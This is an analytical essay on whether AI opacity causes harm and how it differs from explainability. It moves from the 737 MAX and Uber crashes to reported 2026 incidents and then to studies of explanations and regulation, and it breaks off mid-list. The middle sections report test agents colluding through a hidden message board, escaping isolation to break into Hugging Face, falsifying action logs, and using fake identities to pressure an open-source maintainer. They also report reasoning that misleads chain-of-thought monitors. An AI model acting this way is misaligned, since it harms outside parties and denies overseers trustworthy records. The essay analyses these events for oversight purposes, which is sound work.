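When a machine that few people understand causes an accident, it is tempting to blame the lack of understanding. Four questions help to test whether that is fair:

- What was hidden?
- From whom was it hidden?
- Would seeing it have changed the outcome?
- Did the system's autonomy shorten the time people had to react?

Information about a system can be hidden without affecting the outcome, for instance if the people in charge would have carried on anyway. It is hard to establish whether seeing the information would have changed the outcome, because that depends on events that never happened. Often only the people who were responsible for the system have enough data to judge.

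### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a control function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but while the false reading lasted, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

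Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that this omission made it harder for crews to respond. A message warning them that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed should have appeared but did not, because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. A US House committee concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and pilots.

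MCAS followed fixed rules that Boeing's engineers could explain, and it was not a neural network. It was opaque to the pilots only because nobody had told them about it.

Telling them would probably have helped, but the experience of two other crews makes this less certain than it sounds. The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft. They hadn't heard of MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail surface, and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report did not mention this, so the next crew could not learn from it. The Ethiopian pilots flew after Boeing and the FAA had published instructions. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they cut the power too, but could not then move the tail surface by hand. The flight data indicate that they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose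 down again. (American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew had flown the aircraft.)

The missing information therefore very likely contributed to the first crash, but its role in the second is less clear. Software that compared the two sensors, as Boeing's revised version does, would probably have protected both crews regardless of what they knew.

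Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The Lion Air crew were in the air for about eleven minutes, but MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and they spent most of the flight struggling to control the aircraft instead of working out what was wrong with it.

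### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of how she had been moving, so it could not reliably predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds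 left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The car gave the operator no sign that its software was failing to identify something ahead. She could have watched the road herself without that information, but she was looking at her phone. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. An earlier alert might have made her look up, but if every change of classification triggered one, alerts might have sounded so often that operators stopped taking notice.

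Autonomy mattered more here than in the aircraft. A person steering the car has to watch the road and could have used most of the 5.6 seconds to react. The operator had nothing to do until something went wrong, and then had 0.2 seconds to react.

Uber's decisions mattered too, because the company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking system on, and the car avoided the collision in 17. The Board also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone rather well, although she could have prevented the death by watching the road.

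### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a prepared piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

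Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Very little of this was unreadable. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's own technical report on the incident describes a series of warnings:

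- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
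- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents with the break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although other employees had already seen it. The agents' behaviour was therefore partly opaque to the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

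It had not read the training records closely enough either. When it reviewed the model's chains of thought after the incident, it found that cheating had become more frequent during earlier training runs. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed their surroundings in ways nobody had asked for, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

Once agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. People had little time to respond at that stage because hundreds of agents were acting on their own and sharing what they found, but that autonomy does not explain what happened in the six weeks before.

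### Would an alarm have come a day earlier?

OpenAI reports that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The agents set up their new message board on the afternoon of 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's machines came about 60 hours after that, so an alert in the first 36 hours would fit the claim.

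No one outside OpenAI has tested the claim. OpenAI does not describe how it reached this result or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same period. It also developed its methods for finding this kind of behaviour when it already knew about the incident, and a monitor naturally does better on a case its designers have studied. METR had no mandate to check statements in OpenAI's report or to judge whether the company's safeguards and planned remedies work.

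Still, the claim is plausible, because the agents were explicit. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway, mostly to help the other agents. It is less certain that an alert would have prevented the break-in. The alert on 27 June was genuine too, and staff investigated it but let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, and that change may matter as much as the monitor.

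### What investigators could examine afterwards

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what had triggered its behaviour. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

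The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log of an action differ from what they had done. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The altered logs are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which made it more useful as evidence than the record of actions.

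The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR reports that the agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and might have lied without anyone noticing. It thinks it understands this incident less well than it would a simpler one.

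The agents' goal is still slightly uncertain. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. If METR is right, hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that OpenAI had not set up.

The software engineer Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that all of this evidence was text the agents had produced or could try to alter. He says neither report mentions interpretability, and he concludes that the research model "looked unreadable because it went unread". Henry builds probes, so he has an interest in the argument, but he acknowledges that current tools struggle with long episodes involving many agents. It is also unclear what a probe would have added in this case, since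 the text already contained so much evidence that nobody had acted on.

### The British cyber tests

Later in July, AISI had its own incident while testing how well agents could attack simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

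In the most serious run, an agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source program that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It then used invented identities to press the program's maintainer to accept the change. A human maintainer did refuse it, as AISI reports, but Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had already posted a public warning (Reuters, 2026). He had come across the proposal while looking for projects to contribute to. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that he was wrong, and he told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

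Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

Demir and the maintainer did not know that the contributor was an AI agent, or that the same agent was behind the second account supporting it. Knowing this would have made the decision easier, but they did not need it because they had the code. Like the reviewer of the camera footage in Wood and Rebera's example, they could check the agent's claims against evidence that did not depend on the agent. They also had time, since the change could not take effect until the maintainer approved it. AISI's diagram of the run, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers 34.5 hours.

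AISI's staff were watching less closely than the student. They kept records of what the agents did but had no system that checked each action as it happened. On 28 July their general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI says purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner, and that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

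### When reading the reasoning is not enough

After reading everything, AISI still could not tell whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In its reasoning, the model sometimes treated them as real and sometimes as part of the simulation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the agent submitted the harmful change. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the agent continue in a simulated environment. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

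After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its answers about the maintainer often rested on bad inferences. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep one. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

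Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks causes it, though they lack the information about training to confirm this. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between what they said when asked and what they did. The experiments were simulated, and some models suspected this. The researchers say they could not have analysed the incident without access to the reasoning.

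The finding weakens the case for relying on monitors that read chains of thought, because such a monitor may accept an agent's false statement that its target is simulated. Anthropic examined a separate incident with Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably not have flagged it, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. OpenAI's claim about an earlier alarm is easier to believe because its agents wrote that they were breaking the rules.

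### Withheld, unread or unreadable

The 737 MAX is the clearest case of withheld information. People at Boeing understood MCAS, but the pilots and the regulator did not have the information they needed about it. A page in the manual might have helped, while advances in interpretability would not have.

The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved evidence that nobody read, or that people read but did not pass on or act on. The same was true of AISI's incident while it was happening. Both organisations could have stopped their agents earlier using records they already had. In Tempe, the operator missed evidence on the road in front of her, and Uber's design also kept her from seeing the software's difficulties until it was too late.

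Only the analysis of Mythos 5 comes close to showing an opaque system. Experts had its complete written reasoning and could rerun the system many times, but they still couldn't say with confidence what it had "believed" or why its answers and actions diverged. People could stop the attack without answering those questions, because they only needed to see what the agent was doing and know that it was outside the exercise.

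It is not clear that an unreadable network was the decisive cause in any of the four cases. Opacity could still have contributed less directly, because OpenAI or AISI would presumably have restricted internet access beforehand if they had understood their models well enough to predict this behaviour.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Four incidents chosen because they are well documented cannot show how often opacity causes harm. If 80 out of 100 harmful incidents involved systems nobody could read, but 80% of all systems in use were equally hard to read, those figures would not suggest that opacity made harm more likely. To estimate how often opaque systems cause harm, we would also have to count the ones that caused none. To tell whether opacity adds to the risk, we would have to compare them with readable systems doing similar work.

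Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with actual harm was 8% for simple assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say this pattern does not prove that autonomy is dangerous.

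The reason is how the events became public. Researchers find many weaknesses in assistants and report them before anyone gets hurt, whereas most recorded cases with fully autonomous systems came to light through attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The adjusted figures are rough because some groups contain very few cases, but they no longer show a steep rise.

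The record also contains few incidents from ordinary deployment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts twelve incidents in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training or evaluation environments that had a route to public services, and only one in ordinary deployment. Agents may behave better in deployment, where their safeguards are on. Test laboratories may also look harder for incidents and keep better records.

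Incident reports can be biased in either direction. Reports written after something has gone wrong leave out most of the attempts that a safeguard stopped, which makes agents seem more dangerous than they are. But if an opaque system's errors look like correct results, nobody reports them, and the resulting harm is missing from every catalogue. AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122 is unusual because the total is known. Even so, it is a rate of unsanctioned actions in one demanding test with the filters off, not a rate of harm, and it can't be used to separate the effect of opacity from the effects of open internet access or a badly configured task.

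## How does opacity differ from explainability as a governance concern?

Mythos 5 readily gave reasons, but they did not reveal why it kept attacking the open-source program. A system can therefore offer an explanation for everything it does and still be opaque, so a rule that demands explanations may do little to reduce opacity.

Explainability concerns a particular output and the person it affects. For example, someone refused a loan wants a reason they can use, and usually asks for it after the decision. Opacity is a concern about the whole system. Before its builders, operators and regulators let it act, they need to know what it responds to, when it is likely to fail and whether anyone could stop it in time.

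Suppose a lender's program decides 100,000 loan applications a year and refuses 20,000, and 500 of the rejected applicants ask why. The lender could give all 500 a true and helpful reason and still know very little about the program. For example, the lender would learn nothing from those cases about the loans the program should not have granted, because hardly anyone asks why they got a loan.

When a system acts on its own, an explanation may also come too late to help, as Wiener feared. The refused applicant can appeal, but an appeal cannot restore a database that an agent has deleted.

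### Four cases

Whether a person can get a reason for an AI system's decision is a separate question from whether anyone understands the system. The answers can combine in four ways, and a regulator should respond differently to each.

**Opaque, with a plausible explanation.** Suppose the lender's program is a neural network, and a second program supplies a reason for each refusal, such as "your debts are too high for your income". It does this by building a simpler model that roughly imitates the network. The applicant has a reason, but the lender's analysts still don't know how the network decides. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that critics regard such reasons as rationalisations after the fact.

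*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that shows how badly these methods can mislead. An image program analyzed a photograph of a dog. One heatmap marked the parts of the picture that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and another marked the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps were remarkably similar, yet someone who saw only the first might well have found it convincing.

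A regulator should treat the lender's explanation as a claim to test. An inspector can lower the applicant's debts in the file, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. If the network still rejects the application, high debts were at least not the only reason. The inspector can repeat this for a few thousand applicants, including kinds of people the lender seldom sees. Until the regulator has those results, it has no better grounds for letting the network decide alone than if it had no explanation.

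*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes an opaque program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if it recognises signs of a cardiac arrest, but gives no reason. According to Robbins, it is right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. A regulator should ask for results from conditions like those in which the program will run. It should also ask which callers the errors affect, since the program could do well on average but poorly with, say, strong accents, and make sure that operators can still send an ambulance when no alert appears.

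COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, is a statistical model that its makers understand but keep secret. Chesterman reports that its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs a person's history of violence and non-compliance against their age, age at first arrest and education. The company's manual compares this to the way a car insurer estimates the risk of an accident. A statistician could follow the calculation if the company disclosed it.

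The trial judge cited the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. As Chesterman recounts in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because independent factors supported it, but required that judges in future cases receive a written warning about the secrecy and limited accuracy of such software. Even with the warning, judges can't see how a score arises. A regulator should order disclosure instead, if necessary only to the defence and to independent experts under a duty of confidentiality. Experts who examine the tool may decide that it isn't worth using. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

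Some systems are both understood and explained. A benefits office, for example, might use rules that its staff wrote by hand and quote the relevant rule in every refusal. The regulator can then concentrate on whether the rules are lawful and whether the program applies them to correct facts. This is the easiest case, but it still needs supervision. Boeing's engineers could explain every rule in MCAS, yet those rules pushed the noses of two aircraft down when a sensor gave a false reading. Even a regulator who understands a system completely must still ask what the system will do with a false input and how long people will have to react.

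### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

One argument for requiring explanations is that people who see a system's reasons will notice when it is wrong. Early experiments gave little support to this claim. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) groups this result with several later ones. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from a deliberately biased program. The clinicians' diagnoses got worse, and explanations did not significantly help.

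Those experiments mostly used charts, highlighted words or marked-up images. Language models can now explain an answer in fluent prose, and researchers have recently tested whether that helps more. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Each participant judged, in 20 cases, either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only this prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

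The explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In an unplanned analysis, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, which few supervisors do at work, but the explanations still gave them no advantage.

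*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. People who agreed with the conclusion were less likely to notice flaws in the reasoning. They often overlooked missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in such gaps without noticing.

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested five arrangements with 25 people each. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges, so most could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated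 from the paper's reported accuracy rates.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The idea is promising because no other arrangement clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 53% to 47% amounts to about six judgements. People who read the full reasoning were just as accurate overall (60.4%) as those who read the arguments, because they accepted more of the right answers.

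The same figures also weaken the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase "false trust". Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

A more encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer still got the question right 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw an explanation from a language model. When the AI was right, the explanation raised agreement from 62.5% to 89.2%. These figures and the overall scores imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only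 its answers scored 48.5%, so they would have done better to copy them. Those who also read the explanations scored 72.5%, which is better than the AI alone.

Even so, they failed to correct more than half of its errors. Explanations from human experts helped less, with 36.2% of the errors corrected, so the quality of the reasoning may not be the only thing that matters.

The difference between the LSAT and the income predictions probably depends on how much a reader can check. A logic question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. An explanation of why a student will fail refers to a future or hidden fact that isn't on the screen. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations rarely improve joint decisions because they seldom help people verify the answer. *Show me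 the evidence* (2026) also describes studies in which explanations with links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, although few participants opened the links.

A regulator should not count an explanation as a safeguard merely because users find it clear. The company should have to show how many wrong outputs and how many right ones users reject, both with and without the explanation. If explanations make users accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, they may improve the average result while making the worst errors harder to stop.

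### Remedies for different kinds of opacity

Chesterman's remedies depend on why a system is opaque. He suggests disclosure orders for secrecy and experts for complexity. Where a system is naturally opaque and neither remedy is enough, he sees three possibilities: new forms of explanation, acceptance that nobody can explain some machine-made decisions, or a rule that machines should not make certain decisions.

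To choose among these, it helps to ask what the opacity might be hiding. Chesterman distinguishes inferior, impermissible and illegitimate decisions. Secrecy protected an inferior product at Volkswagen, whose engine software misled regulators about how much its cars polluted. Amazon had to shut down a program for screening job applications because it had learned from ten years of data to mark down women, which is impermissible even if doing so predicts past hiring well. A criminal sentence based on a machine's forecast can be illegitimate, however accurate the forecast, because a court has to reach its sentence by public reasoning.

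Tests can reveal a good deal about the first two problems without anyone having to interpret a network. Testers can measure a car's emissions on the road, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But tests can't supply the missing reasoning behind a prison sentence. A limit on use therefore makes most sense where people have a claim to the reasoning as well as to a good result, and less sense for something like a medicine, which mainly has to work.

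Disclosure also relies on the assumption that the system will behave the same way after someone looks at it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, by Tony Rost, examines where that assumption fails and rates the value of disclosure for each of six forms of opacity.

| Form | What stands in the way | Rost's example | Does disclosure restore oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps an understandable system secret | COMPAS | Yes |
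| Complexity | There is more to review than the reviewers can manage | Over 1,250 medical devices with AI on the US market | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical committees turn words such as "fairness" into engineering standards | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Inspectors have nothing they can physically count | Proposals to inspect AI as the UN's nuclear agency inspects reactors | No |
| Adversarial | The system recognises a test and changes its behaviour | AISI's evaluations | No |
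| Self-referential | A company writes, runs and interprets its own tests | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

The table suggests that no single remedy is enough. For instance, publishing more documents about medical devices does little to help a regulator that already has too many to read. The regulator can review the riskiest devices first, but it will still know little about the rest. And a committee that decides what "fairness" means in an AI standard may hide a political choice in a technical document, even if every program remains readable.

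Rost bases the scheme on six existing arrangements, rates them without other raters and offers the pattern as hypotheses. Some of the ratings look too absolute. Access to a model's internal activity can help with adversarial opacity, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's visit to OpenAI gave outsiders a partial view of a company that had been judging its own systems, although they depended on OpenAI for access. Epistemic opacity is also an awkward category, because Rost groups it with the forms that better institutions or information can improve but also writes that no institutional reform could make AI capabilities countable.

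Rost observes that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding its architecture, which is especially relevant to systems that act alone. Regulators may therefore still be able to stop a system when disclosure no longer helps, provided that someone can tell when to stop it. Wiener worried about whether anyone could.

### Should the law forbid weapons that nobody can explain?

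An explanation given after a weapon has been used comes too late for the people it hit. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* applies a principle from civilian rules on automated decisions to this problem. Explicability here means that people can understand how a technology works internally well enough to hold someone accountable for its use. The civilian rules require it both of the system itself and as part of the response to people harmed by automated processing.

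Article 36 argues that a legal duty of explicability would prohibit certain ways for an autonomous weapon to function. It would rule out any weapon that nobody could effectively understand or explain, however well the weapon had performed in trials. For weapons that remained lawful, governments could examine explicability during development, and the duty would help courts judge how soldiers had used them. Despite its name, the duty is mainly a rule about opacity, because it can ban a weapon based on what people know before they use it.

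In a later statement, Article 36 (2024) expresses the requirement as duties on users, who should understand the system sufficiently, assess where they intend to use it, and limit where and how long it operates so that they can still apply the law meaningfully. Article 36 would prohibit any system that users could not operate under those conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) likewise wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain.

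The rule's effect depends on how much a commander must know about the weapon. It would forbid all deep learning if the commander had to know what every weight in a network does, and almost nothing if it were enough to know that the weapon usually hits tanks. A more workable test would be whether the commander can say in which places and conditions the weapon is likely to choose a wrong target, and can keep it out of them.

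Wood is sceptical of the need for explainability in war, but not of the need to understand weapons. Many autonomous weapons already in service contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signals that radar stations emit, and a soldier who can predict this doesn't need an explanation of each strike. Some opaque systems may be acceptable too. An AI pilot's decisions may be impossible to explain, but in a dogfight between fighter jets it has few chances to attack the wrong target.

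Wood's main objection is about timing. If a weapon operates with no human watching, explanations have "zero value" during the mission because nobody is there to read them. Explanations given in advance would have to cover every angle, lighting condition and temperature in which the weapon might encounter a target, so they would be either too long to use or incomplete. When a soldier supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that causes an error, and a full one takes too long to read in combat.

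Wood thinks explanations can even do harm by making commanders believe that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides them. He would rather soldiers train for a long time with the particular machine they will use, as handlers do with military animals, until they can reliably predict its behavior. He thinks explanations are mainly useful to engineers, who can use them to find faults before a mission or after something has gone wrong.

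This is a strong case against relying on explanations during battle, and it fits the experiments with civilian users. It is much weaker as an objection to Article 36, because Wood's own solution requires soldiers to know in advance how the weapon will behave. Experience can teach them this only for conditions like those they trained in. A software update can also change a machine's behaviour overnight, which doesn't happen with a dog. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their weapons to avoid wrong targets, but a legal duty exists partly for those that don't.

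### Which decisions need an explanation?

Robbins argues that people who demand "explicable AI" should require explanations for a machine's harmful decisions, not for the machine itself. If his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why, but if she suddenly starts to dance, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. The hitting needs a reason because it is harmful, and nobody concludes from this that all children must be explicable.

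A principle that applied to every AI system would therefore rule out useful ones with no benefit. When a bank's software flags a card payment as possible fraud, it locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer knows whether they made the purchase, so the bank mostly needs to know how often the software is right. Robbins puts the detector for cardiac arrests in the same group, arguing that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it.

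That last claim is a little hasty. Operators who come to rely on the alert may listen less carefully when there is no alert, as work on automation bias would suggest. Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to show that a particular algorithm can't cause harm.

For decisions that do need an explanation, such as refusing a loan, Robbins sees a catch-22. A list of the factors behind the refusal is useful only to someone who knows which factors are acceptable. But if people already know that, he argues, they can write the rules by hand and don't need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions, a stricter position than most advocates of explainable AI take.

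The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A bank may know that income and debt are acceptable factors and that race is not, and still not know how much weight each acceptable factor deserves. Machine learning can find the weights, and an explanation could then reveal that the program had used a forbidden factor. Robbins has a better point about quantities. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her can't easily judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal, so someone with the right expertise has to see the explanation.

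Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a "black box problem". Words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether any technical method has achieved interpretability. More importantly, people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan argues for pursuing those ends directly, because treating interpretability as the goal rules out other solutions before anyone has considered them.

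To find out whether a lender discriminates against women, for example, an auditor can compare its decisions for men and women with similar finances. This may be more informative than explanations of individual decisions, since each refusal might come with a respectable reason even if the lender refuses women more often. But auditors have to decide which groups to compare. If a network treats people badly because of a combination of facts that nobody has thought of, the comparison won't reveal it, though reading the network might, at least in principle. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger for harms people can name in advance than for agents that might do something no one anticipated.

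### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, focuses on the people in charge of a system rather than the system itself. Whoever decided that the system was suitable for its job must have had reasons, and others can demand to see them. For example, an advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular ad, but it knows what the system is for, measures whether people click, and keeps paying for it because the results are good. Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice, since the company could have built the system to record more.

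Kroll argues that complexity is no excuse, since the makers of very complex aviation systems still give robust safety guarantees. A company that trains a model on whatever data it has, without asking what the results should capture, has created the obstacle itself. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to put such inadequate technology to use.

Kroll has little faith in a right to an explanation, which some laws grant in some form. It may not help the individual much, and it leaves out effects on whole groups. Suppose a model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily buy better clothes to fool the model. Kroll thinks the lender should discover and reject such a rule while validating the model, before any customer has to ask for an explanation. He wants policy to make companies record and reveal the assumptions behind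 a system, the choices they made in building it, and their reasons for thinking it adequate.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports much of this. People could question OpenAI's decision to continue the test after several warnings without understanding how a neural network works internally. A record of why the company thought its isolation measures were adequate would have given a regulator something definite to examine.

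But Kroll wrote mostly about software with a specified purpose. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list everything customers will ask it to do, so the developer can judge the agent adequate for only some of its eventual uses. A complete account of the developer's choices also shows what people intended the network to learn, which may differ from what it learned. Kroll could fairly answer that a company with no grounds for trusting an agent to handle payments shouldn't let it do so. Under that standard, some of the opacity remains, but the company is responsible for acting despite it.

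### Can institutions make up for opacity?

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, accept that people will never fully understand some systems, and ask what institutions should do about it. Their framework is called LoBOX, short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability". It has three stages:

1. Reduce *accidental* opacity, which comes from things like poor documentation, confusing screens or unnecessary secrecy.
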